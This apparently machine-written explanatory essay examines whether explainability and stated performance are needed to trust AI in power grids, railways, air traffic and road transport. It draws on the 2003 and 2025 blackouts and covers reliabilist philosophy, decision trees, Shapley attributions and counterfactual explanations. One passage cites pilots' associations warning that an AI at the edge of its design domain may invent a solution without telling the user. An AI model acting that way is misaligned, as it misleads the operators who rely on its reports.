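# Explainability and stated performance as conditions for trusting AI in power grids and transport

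## How AI is used in power grids and transport, and what failure costs

Power grids, railways, air traffic control and road transport run continuously, with little spare capacity and little time to correct mistakes. Their operators increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict demand, suggest decisions and, in some places, carry them out. AI here mostly means software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Because a failure can injure people or cut off power to millions, operators and regulators want reasons to rely on this software before it is installed. They often propose two conditions. The first is explainability, a system's ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it produces its results. The second is stated performance, which means that the supplier says where the system works and how well. How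 much either condition matters depends on what the AI does and what happens when it fails.

### Uses in four sectors

Grid operators have to match generation to demand at every moment and keep every line below the load at which it would overheat. Much of the AI they use helps them plan ahead. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, and that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026) finds a similar range of uses in Britain and adds that autonomous grid operation is neither mature nor common anywhere in the world. Some tools, including GridOptions, have reached the control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions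 the first AI-based decision-support tool to enter service with a transmission system operator, the company that runs a region's high-voltage network.

Software has also begun to adjust electricity demand outside the control room. T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) describes a several-day trial at a London data centre. Over more than 200 simulated grid events, software from Emerald AI cut the centre's demand by up to 40 per cent without interrupting key computing tasks. In one scenario, it cut demand by about 30 per cent within 30 seconds.

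On a railway, one late train can disrupt many others, and dispatchers must decide which trains wait and which take another route. Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System monitors traffic in real time and offers dispatchers routing options. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, has an automatic dispatching assistant meant to make rerouting better and faster. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who surveyed these tools in 2025, note that traffic management still relies heavily on operations research, in which engineers write optimisation models by hand, though interest in machine learning is growing.

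The capacity of airspace depends on how many aircraft air traffic controllers can safely monitor, and forecasters expect traffic to grow by about 2 per cent a year. One line of work therefore applies software to planning, up to seven days before a flight, when staff have plenty of time to review a recommendation. Controllers keep the final responsibility for safety. Research on more capable agents runs in simulators. AI4REALNET, a project with European Union and Swiss funding, uses BlueSky for air traffic, Flatland for railways and Grid2Op for power grids (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024, *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*).

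AI has the most control in road vehicles. Driver-assistance systems steer and brake while a driver watches the road, and Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

### Four roles

What a buyer should ask of these systems depends largely on who stands between the output and the physical network.

| Role | Example | Who can stop an error | What the evidence must cover |
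|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Tomorrow's electricity demand | The planners who use the forecast | Past forecasts against what happened, unusual days included |
| Advice to an operator | Routing options for a late train | The operator, by rejecting the advice | The quality of the advice, and what operators do with good and bad advice |
| Action under supervision | A car that steers while the driver watches | The supervisor, given enough time | The system's errors, and how often and how fast supervisors correct them |
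| Action without supervision | A taxi with no driver | Nobody; only built-in safeguards remain | Behaviour across the full range of operating conditions, before deployment |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. A forecast that feeds straight into an automatic purchase of reserve power is already a form of action. Supervision can also come to exist in name only. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, AI tools are helping to create a grid that works second by second, much faster than human operators can respond. A person supervising such a system will usually see an error only after it has affected the grid.

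An AI system's role does not determine how serious its failure would be. The *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for electric utilities, sorts AI applications by the consequence of failure, on four levels from low to highest, and separately by technical readiness. It treats AI as an assistant to human judgement, so most of the applications it recommends fall in the forecasting and advice rows of the table.

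### Learned models and the N-1 rule

The congestion adviser, a hypothetical tool used here as an example, recommends switching actions to a transmission operator about ten times a day, when a power line is overloaded or soon will be. The operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. Switching works because electricity divides among all the paths open to it, in inverse proportion to their impedance (their opposition to alternating current), so opening or closing one circuit breaker changes the load on many lines at once. Choosing a configuration is hard because even twenty breakers, each open or closed, allow about a million of them.

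The adviser is built around a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The model takes the state of the grid (voltages, line loads, breaker positions) as input and outputs a recommended action. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs score well, producing a trained model. The examples used in training are called the training data. For the adviser, these could be records of past grid states and the actions that experienced operators took.

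Records of that kind are limited, and a model that copies operators will not find what operators missed. Developers can turn instead to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Mussi and colleagues state the problem as a Markov decision process. At time step t the environment is in state s_t and the agent takes action a_t. A function P(s′|s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) gives the reward. A policy π sets the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps:

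π* = argmax_π E_π [ R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H) ]

The adviser's developers might subtract points for every overloaded line and a few more for every switching operation. Anything they leave out of R has no influence on the policy, so if they forget to penalise high voltage, training won't discourage the adviser from causing it.

Learned behaviour also undermines traceability, on which safety engineering depends. Engineers of conventional safety software turn each written requirement into design, code and tests, and keep a record that lets an assessor trace these steps in either direction. If a requirement forbids any action that would cut a hospital's only supply, the assessor can find and read the code that enforces it. Training adjusts all of a model's numbers together to raise a single score, and engineers generally cannot find a group of numbers that corresponds to the hospital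 rule. Even if the model complies in ten thousand test cases, they cannot identify why it would comply in the next one.

RAND warns that AI may make erratic decisions in natural disasters and other emergencies that are poorly represented in its training data, which is when grid operators most need help.

The N-1 rule governs almost everything the adviser may recommend. It requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component, such as a generator or a transmission line. For example, two identical parallel lines that can each carry 100 megawatts (MW) are within their limits when each carries 60 MW. But if one fails, the other must carry 120 MW, so the grid is already in breach of the rule even though every meter reads normal. A tool that checked only for present overloads would miss this. When a component does fail, the operators have to work out the new worst case and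 adjust the grid to survive that too. The North American policy in force in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

### Two blackouts

The blackout that the task force investigated cut power to an area with about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada lost a net 18.9 million working hours.

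It began in Ohio, in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind it, and no further alarms came out. The server hosting the software failed at 14:41, and its programs, including the stalled one, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The system automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the fault. The alarms were still frozen, and nobody had checked with the control room.

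Most of the rest of the system kept collecting valid measurements, but the operators had no reason to check them. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, they dismissed the call because they had no matching alarm. Between 15:05 and 15:42 three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, one of them at only 44 per cent of its rated load. Once the first line was lost, the system no longer met the N-1 rule, and FirstEnergy did not know. An operator told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, almost an hour and a half after they had stopped. The wider collapse came a few minutes after 16:00.

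Besides the alarm program, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed poor tree trimming, FirstEnergy's weak understanding of its own network and inadequate diagnostic support from the regional coordinator. The alarm program was a decision aid, though not AI, and it failed silently, giving the operators no sign that anything was wrong. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to warn them that the program had stopped working. The congestion adviser could fail in the same way, because if it froze, its empty screen would look the same as on a quiet afternoon.

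Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 in the most severe European blackout for more than 20 years. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, both countries lost their entire load, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, and restoration took 16 and 12 hours respectively. A 49-member panel under ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final official investigation, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The panel found no single root cause. Voltage rose quickly, causing generators to disconnect, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

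Several things that should have held the voltage down did not. Many wind and solar plants kept their reactive power (the part of alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields and raises or lowers voltage) in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond when voltage changed. Conventional power stations did not control voltage effectively. Staff connected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. The first of three large groups of generators dropped out at 12:32:57, and within 24 seconds the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

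Investigators attributed neither blackout to AI, but the Iberian one has some relevance to it because of its speed and novelty. A recommendation that needed an operator's approval would have been little use in those 24 seconds. A tool like the congestion adviser would have had to help earlier, perhaps in the two hours after 10:30, when the voltage first began to vary markedly. It was also the first European blackout caused by overvoltage, so a model trained only on past European blackouts would have had no example of it. Yu suggests training models on simulations of extreme cases, including this one. That would help with the next overvoltage event, but people can only simulate the extreme cases they think of.

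### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

FirstEnergy's operators trusted their alarms for more than an hour after the alarms had ceased to be trustworthy. Trusting a system here means relying on it, and a system is trustworthy if it merits that reliance for a particular task under particular conditions. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) of NIST, the American standards institute, write that AI adoption in critical infrastructure depends on the systems being trustworthy, and they list needs such as deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation.

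A sound tool can also go unused. Yu found that without clear frameworks for testing and monitoring, organisations may stay cautious even where the technology is mature.

An AI tool may deserve trust in one setting but not in another. RAND researchers ran thousands of power grid simulations, increasing the number of operators who had AI. Overall performance began to slip because operators without AI struggled to understand the unexpected moves of those who had it, a problem that testing one tool in one control room would have missed.

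Assurance means producing and communicating evidence that a system meets stated criteria. For the congestion adviser, the easiest evidence to collect is the record of which recommendations the operators accepted or rejected, about 3,650 decisions a year. A high acceptance rate would show that operators trust the adviser. To find out whether that trust is justified, an engineer would have to check whether each accepted action relieved the overload and kept the grid within the N-1 rule, and simulate the rejected actions to see what effect they would have had.

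## Whether explanation and stated performance are necessary for trust

People who want both explainability and stated performance before they rely on an AI system usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Relying on a system is justified only with evidence that it will work in the case at hand.
2. An average record is weak evidence about rare or new cases.
3. A performance envelope, which states a system's operating conditions and the performance claimed within them, identifies the cases that the record covers. An explanation gives evidence about the particular case.
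4. So a performance envelope and an explanation are both conditions of justified reliance.

Suppose the congestion adviser made 3,650 recommendations last year and 3,620 of them (99.2 per cent) were right. Fifty of the recommendations were made while a major line was out of service for maintenance, and only 30 of those were right. An operator who knew only the yearly average would trust the adviser far too much on the next maintenance day. An envelope that excluded maintenance would warn the operator, and an explanation might reveal that the adviser had assumed the line was in service.

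The fourth statement does not follow from the first three, because an envelope and an explanation may both supply useful evidence without being the only possible sources of it. Much of the philosophical dispute is about what could replace them.

### Evidence and reliability

Some philosophers reject the demand for evidence. Under process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer does not know that the process is reliable.

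Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapted this theory to computer simulations, which nobody can follow step by step. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, by which a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if no human could ever know them all, given limited time and memory. Most scientific computing is essentially opaque, so if justification required checking every step, scientists would have no grounds for believing the results of a large simulation.

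Durán and Formanek look for grounds outside the calculation. Under their computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They name four sources of reliability:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the real world
- robustness analysis, which compares differently built models to see whether they give the same result
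- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge, which is weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic

Durán later extended the account from simulations to algorithms in general. Engineers could apply all four to the congestion adviser, for instance by comparing the line loads it predicts with metered loads. None of the four involves explaining an individual recommendation.

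Computational reliabilism still requires evidence. Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman by asking users to give reasons for thinking that the four sources are themselves reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. FirstEnergy's control room in 2003 illustrates why the extra requirement matters. Once the alarm program had stalled, it was no longer a reliable process, so by Goldman's standard the operators were no longer justified in believing that the grid was normal, but the standard would not have helped them find that out.

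A regulator deciding whether to approve the adviser has the same difficulty, because the adviser may be reliable but the regulator can act only on evidence that it is. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on computational reliabilism, argues that people with a stake in a computational system have a responsibility not to simply assume that its results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. The demand for evidence is therefore reasonable, provided that evidence about the process can count as well as evidence about the single output.

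### Average records and new conditions

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can be enough for trust. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Medical theories have often been less reliable than trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials proved them wrong. London concluded that a general preference for explainable models over more accurate ones would harm patients.

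London wanted developers to find the limits beyond which a system's accuracy breaks down, and regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which developers had validated it, even if its average accuracy was good. He also wanted trials to compare each system with existing practice before hospitals adopted it. This amounts to requiring a performance envelope, so his objection applies only to requiring an explanation.

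The comparison with drugs is imperfect for power grids. A drug with a rare side effect harms patients one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing it after the first few cases, but one wrong switching action could black out a region before anyone had learned from it.

Philosophers disagree about which past cases should count when judging reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, measured in situations like the present one, from global reliability, measured across all or many uses. The adviser's 99.2 per cent is a global figure, and its 60 per cent on maintenance days is a local one. The operator needs a local figure, but that figure could cover any day with a line out, any winter day with that particular line out, or only days with exactly today's loads. Narrower groups resemble the present case more closely but contain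 fewer past cases, and the narrowest may contain none.

Humphreys raised a different problem for reliabilists: a system with an excellent success rate can still make a rare error so serious that people should stop calling it reliable. Durán (2025) accepts the problem in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* and replies that reliability depends on the conditions of use. A face-recognition program that works on uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Its users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers extend the program to handle masked faces.

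One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket that failed in 1996. Engineers had reused a navigation module from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. The module's software had to convert the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value was too large, and the rocket left its course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. The earlier flights had shown that the module worked on Ariane 4's trajectories, but they were very poor evidence that it would work on Ariane 5's.

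People can suspend their trust when conditions change only if they notice the change, and some relevant conditions are ones nobody has thought of. Durán describes an error by NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. It wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. A supplier could have stated NarxCare's operating conditions in good faith and at length without mentioning pets.

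### What an explanation adds

London's argument is strongest in fields where people understand causes poorly. He contrasted medicine with structural engineering, where an engineer can justify a bridge's design from its materials and expected loads. Power grids are more like bridges, because engineers can calculate how opening a breaker will redistribute power. If the adviser's explanation is that opening a certain breaker will move 30 MW to a line with 50 MW to spare, the operator can check it.

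However, the operator is checking a claim about the grid. An ordinary power-flow program could produce the same figures for a recommendation from any source, including an opaque model. Many methods of explaining black boxes instead describe which inputs led the model to its output.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 against relying on explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions. These explanations often come from a second, simpler model fitted to the black box's outputs. The second model cannot match the first perfectly, or nobody would need the first. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases. At ten recommendations a day, the congestion adviser's operator would get about one wrong explanation a day and would not know which one it was. Even when the two models agree, they may have used different inputs. Boris Babic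 and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, make a related point about medical AI, that decisions are still based on the opaque function after an explanation is added.

Rudin would instead build an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow from input to output. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. She argues that interpretable models are often just as accurate as others when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. Her remedy therefore looks more promising for the control-room adviser, whose voltages, line loads and breaker positions are variables of that kind, than for a driverless car, which has to interpret camera images. But choosing among a million breaker configurations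 may still require a model too large for anyone to follow.

London and Rudin both doubt the value of explaining a black-box model after it is built, but London would still rely on the model if it had been tested, while Rudin would replace it with an interpretable one. They can agree when an interpretable model performs as well as the black box. When it performs worse, a buyer has to weigh the measured loss of accuracy against the errors that people might catch by reading the model.

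Developers faced that choice with a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia. They found that the most accurate version rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. They preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replied that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needed care.

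The congestion adviser could go wrong in a similar way. It might learn from past records that a certain line never overloads, when the line stayed within its limits only because operators always relieved it early. Testing the adviser on the decision it will inform, as London recommends, would expose the error. But someone has to think of that test, and reading the model is one way to come up with it.

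*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations added afterwards, even approximate ones, can help users understand how a black box behaves, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability even where it reduces accuracy. They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build them. A hospital gains nothing from an accurate tool that its doctors ignore, so their preference matters for adoption, but it is not evidence that the interpretable tool's outputs are correct.

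### The pilots' position and Ofgem's

Pilots' associations object much more firmly to black boxes. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (December 2025), the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations consider a system unsuitable if people cannot understand or trace its inputs, processing and decisions. This applies on board aircraft and in safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. They say an AI tool should offer a pilot options, never one fixed outcome, and should show how it selected them and its level of confidence. The associations want trust to come from transparency, certification, understanding and training, and they warn that promoting trust as a branding exercise would make systems less safe.

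Pilots remain accountable for the outcome of decisions they make with AI, and the associations argue partly on this basis that pilots need a matching degree of control and understanding. A tool's good record does not fully answer this argument, because after an accident, a pilot who had followed an unexplained suggestion to divert could defend the decision only by citing that record. The associations also have an interest of their own, since automation would reduce the authority of the pilots they represent.

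Their standard would exclude most machine learning if it required a complete understanding of the system. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Great Britain's energy regulator, states that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". Ofgem attributes this to their dependence on training data, the complexity of their tasks or the very large and unstructured range of possible inputs. It asks for controls in proportion to the risk and does not conclude that energy companies should avoid these systems.

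Ofgem overstates the difference between AI and other systems when it adds that non-AI systems may be fully tested and explained. A conventional program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches has about a billion billion possible paths, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. Some learned models, meanwhile, are as short as Rudin's three rules. For any large system, AI or not, a regulator has to decide how much testing and explanation is enough for a particular use.

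In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, treats the limits of human comprehension as a challenge for developers to manage. It covers explainability separately from the operational design domain, the specified conditions under which a system should work. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA wants explainability so that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. An explanation could serve that purpose without proving that any particular output was correct.

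### Four cases

A condition is necessary if reliance is never justified without it, and sufficient if reliance is always justified with it. Something that is neither can still be evidence, meaning that it gives a reason to expect a correct output. Four versions of the congestion adviser help show whether explanation and stated performance are necessary, sufficient, or only evidence.

Explanation is not strictly necessary for trust. If an adviser that nobody can explain had made 36,500 recommendations over ten years on the same network, with good records of the conditions and results, an operator could reasonably follow it on an ordinary day. Similarly, a doctor in 1950 could reasonably prescribe aspirin without knowing how it worked.

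However, the record would have to show whether each action kept the grid within the N-1 rule, because an action that breaches the rule looks successful as long as no component fails. The record would also become less useful if the network changed, for instance if new solar farms reversed the usual flow on some lines.

In medicine, a 2025 review led by Blackman found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all AI that lacks explainability. This distinction is plausible because a doctor or operator can reject bad advice when AI only advises. But explanations would not necessarily make an autonomous system safe. In a driverless taxi, nobody can use an explanation when the car makes a decision, so it would mainly help engineers and accident investigators.

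A transparent but untested adviser might consist of a single rule: when a line is overloaded, switch it off and let the others carry the load. Anyone can understand this rule, and it completely and accurately explains every output. But if two identical lines with a limit of 100 MW each carry 110 MW, following the rule would switch one off and leave 220 MW on the other. Transparency is therefore not sufficient for trust, though it has value as evidence because it made the flaw easy to find.

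An engineer could calculate the effect of a better rule in every permitted configuration. People rely on similar calculations when they cross a new bridge. A record of past use is therefore unnecessary where the theory is well established, but someone still has to demonstrate how well the system will perform.

A new, opaque adviser could become usable if a separate program checked every recommendation by simulating the action and then the loss of each component. Durán acknowledges the concern that cross-checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, and he would reserve cross-checking for critical cases. For the congestion adviser, checking a recommendation takes much less computation than searching for one. On a grid with 1,000 components, checking one configuration takes about 1,000 simulations, while searching a million configurations by checking each one would take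 about a billion.

The operator could then rely on an approved action without an explanation or a performance record from the adviser. But the checking program would need its own performance envelope, because it might approve a dangerous action if it left out voltage or had a breaker's position wrong. It would also need to be independent of the adviser, unlike FirstEnergy's backup server, which inherited the stalled alarm program. It would have nothing to check if the adviser froze and made no recommendation.

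The last adviser explains its outputs but is working outside its ODD. Its developers designed it for a network with every line in service, and one line is now out for maintenance. It recommends opening a breaker and explains that the power will move to a parallel line, but that is the line out for maintenance. The explanation may be faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the output, but the recommendation is still wrong. The explanation might help an alert operator notice the mistake, though a hurried one might find it convincing. ECA and IFALPA warn that an AI system at the limit of its ODD may stop responding or invent a solution without making this clear to the user.

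The argument's conclusion should therefore be that reliance requires evidence that the case at hand falls within conditions where the thing relied on, be it the adviser, a checking program or an engineer's calculation, performs well enough. Stated performance is necessary in this sense but not sufficient, because the statement may omit a condition that matters or the operator may not know that conditions have changed. Explanation is evidence, and it is most useful when there are few past cases and someone has the time and knowledge to check it against the grid.

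## What counts as an explanation, and how faithful the methods are

Suppliers use "explanation" for anything from a chart of input weights to a paragraph of fluent text. An operator can treat an explanation as evidence about a recommendation only if it reflects how the system produced that recommendation. Aviation has the most detailed definition of what an explanation should provide.

### EASA's definition and its two audiences

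EASA's concept paper of March 2024 defines explainability as providing understandable, reliable and relevant information, with a level of detail and timing appropriate to the recipient.

Operational explanations go to the person using the system, in time to affect a decision, while development explanations go to engineers and certifiers before deployment or to investigators after an event. Engineers want to know where a model performs badly and whether its training data biased it. A pilot wants to know whether a suggested diversion makes sense, and EASA considers an explanation relevant if the pilot can use it to judge that.

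EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when the situation is too urgent to read it. Pilots then have to rely on what they learned about the system in training, which the agency calls latent explainability. Investigators need a record that starts automatically whenever the system runs and lets them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. A tool that recommends actions, like the congestion adviser, needs both kinds of explanation, whereas a fully autonomous system needs only the development kind. EASA also treats evidence of performance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers impractical without confidence that the model works as intended.

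EASA is revising the concept paper. Its paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities dates the draft, Proposed Issue 03, to 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly written knowledge) and operations in which the human is remote or absent, according to EASA's announcement, which invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that evidently describes the draft, reports the same split between operational and development explanations. Its paraphrase of the definition of explainability is close to the old definition, but we can't tell from it whether EASA changed the wording.

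Explainability can be confused with interpretability, transparency and traceability. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) observe that authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" in different, sometimes conflicting, senses. It helps to keep "interpretability" for models that people can read, such as Rudin's three rules. Explainability is broader because a model that nobody can follow may still be explained by a separate method. Transparency concerns what a supplier discloses about a system, including its data, design and limits. Traceability concerns records, such as the path of data from collection through labelling to a decision.

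A supplier could publish all ten million numbers in the congestion adviser's model, which would make it transparent but not interpretable. The supplier could also document the origin of every training case and still be unable to explain a single recommendation.

### Models simple enough to read

Mussi and colleagues group explanation methods for grids, railways and air traffic into counterfactuals, feature importance and visualisation, all of which can be applied to an existing model. The alternative is to build a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a decision tree, which sorts cases by comparing one measurement at a time with a threshold.

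Grid engineers have studied decision trees since the 1980s for security assessment, the task of judging whether the grid would survive a fault. They simulate thousands of grid states and label each one secure or insecure. An algorithm then looks for the comparison that best separates the labels. A common measure of how mixed a group's labels are is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of insecure cases in the group. It equals the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group have different labels.

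Suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated states are insecure, which gives an impurity of 0.32. Splitting them by whether line A carries more than 400 MW produces a group of 300 with 180 insecure states and a group of 700 with 20. The weighted average impurity falls to 0.18. The algorithm tries many splits, keeps the best, and repeats this within each group until the groups are nearly pure or the tree reaches a size limit.

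Sun, Likhate and colleagues tested this approach in *An Online Dynamic Security Assessment Scheme Using Phasor Measurements and Decision Trees* (2007), using a model of the Entergy network in the southern United States with 2,100 nodes, 2,600 lines and 240 generators. Their scheme builds decision trees in advance, updates them periodically and applies them to live measurements.

The operator sees a short path through the decision tree, such as "line A carries more than 400 MW and a nearby generator is off, so the state is insecure." This explanation is faithful by construction because the path is the whole calculation. A computer can follow it in microseconds. Most of the computation goes into the simulation beforehand, which engineers must repeat when the network changes.

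Larger decision trees are harder to read. A tree with four levels of comparisons has at most 16 endings, while one with twelve levels can have 4,096. Even a short path is easy to misread, because the 400 MW threshold need not be a physical limit. Line A's load may just indicate heavy transfers across the region. If so, relieving line A alone would not make the grid secure.

### Shapley attribution

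When a model is too large to read, engineers often ask how much each input contributed to an output. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among people who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his method to machine learning under the name SHAP.

Suppose a model predicts the risk that a line will overload. The risk is 0.10 with neither high wind nor a line outage, 0.30 with high wind alone, 0.40 with the outage alone and 0.90 with both. When both are present, the method must divide a rise of 0.80 between them. The amount each factor adds depends on which is counted first, so the method averages each factor's contribution over both orders.

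| Order | Added by wind | Added by the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, then outage | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Outage, then wind | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The attributions, 0.35 for wind and 0.45 for the outage, add up to 0.80. For n inputs, the attribution to input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S.

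The user usually sees a bar for each input. Restoring the line would reduce the risk from 0.90 to 0.30, a reduction of 0.60, but a user could easily take the chart to mean a reduction of 0.45. The difference arises because the two factors together raise the risk by 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and Shapley's formula splits that extra amount equally between them. The bars therefore explain a prediction but don't forecast the effect of an action, which an operator needs to know before opening a breaker.

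Exact calculation is slow because the number of combinations doubles with each input. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. Software usually evaluates a sample of the combinations, which takes seconds but adds sampling error. Faster exact methods exist for models built from decision trees.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what it means for a model to "not have" an input. Most models need a value for every input, so the software must substitute one for whatever is missing. Physics ties grid measurements so closely together that the choice of that value can change the answer.

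In a simple example, two meters at opposite ends of a line always agree, and both read high in one case out of eight. A model uses only meter A and predicts a risk of 0.90 when that meter reads high and 0.10 otherwise, so its average prediction is 0.20. Today both meters read high, so the explanation has to account for a rise of 0.70 above the average.

If the software fills in a missing reading while ignoring the other meter, A gets 0.70 and B gets nothing. This correctly describes the model, but the calculation includes cases in which one end of the line is heavily loaded and the other is not. The grid never produces such cases, so a model that used both meters would not have been trained on them, and its outputs for them could be arbitrary.

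If the software uses only values consistent with the known reading, a high reading on B implies a high reading on A. Either meter alone then raises the prediction to 0.90, so each gets 0.35, although the model never uses B. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application.

If retraining produced a model that averaged the two meters, it would make the same predictions on every real case, but filling in readings independently would now give each meter 0.35 instead of giving A the full 0.70. An engineer who compared the charts from before and after retraining might look for a change in the grid when there had been none.

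### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for an alternative input x′ that minimises

λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x the actual input, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term pushes the model's output towards y′, and the second keeps x′ close to x. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

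An operator using the congestion adviser might be told that it would have recommended no action if line A had carried 380 MW instead of 430 MW. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by running the model once with the changed input. Shapley attributions have no equally simple check.

However, several counterfactuals can be true at once. Suppose the overload model raises an alarm when the risk reaches 0.50. Calmer wind would have lowered today's risk to 0.40, and restoring the line would have lowered it to 0.30, so either would have prevented the alarm. If the software showed only the wind counterfactual, the explanation would be correct, but the operator could not act on it because operators can't control the wind.

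The search can also produce physically impossible grid states. Power flow on one line cannot change by 50 MW while every other measurement stays the same, so the software should solve the power-flow equations for each candidate. If each solution took 20 milliseconds, checking 1,000 candidates would take 20 seconds. Skipping this step would make the search much faster, but the operator might receive advice based on an impossible state.

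Operators often have a more specific question, such as why the tool chose one action over another. Where a good simulator exists, engineers can run both actions and compare the outcomes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent trained by Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages en route air traffic in the United Kingdom. The project's simulator reproduces London's area control centre and draws on data from more than 20 million flights. Engineers could use such a simulator to replay the same traffic with the instruction the agent rejected. This would show what would have happened, but not necessarily why the agent ranked that instruction lower.

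### Saliency maps

Models that interpret camera images have hundreds of thousands of inputs, so a chart with a bar for each input would be useless. A saliency map instead colours the parts of the image that most affected the output.

Cima and colleagues illustrate several versions with a neural network that detects aircraft. The simplest, occlusion, slides a plain rectangle over the picture and records how far the predicted probability falls at each position. The network gave a probability of 0.91 that the image contained a helicopter when one patch was covered and 0.99 when another was, so the first patch mattered more.

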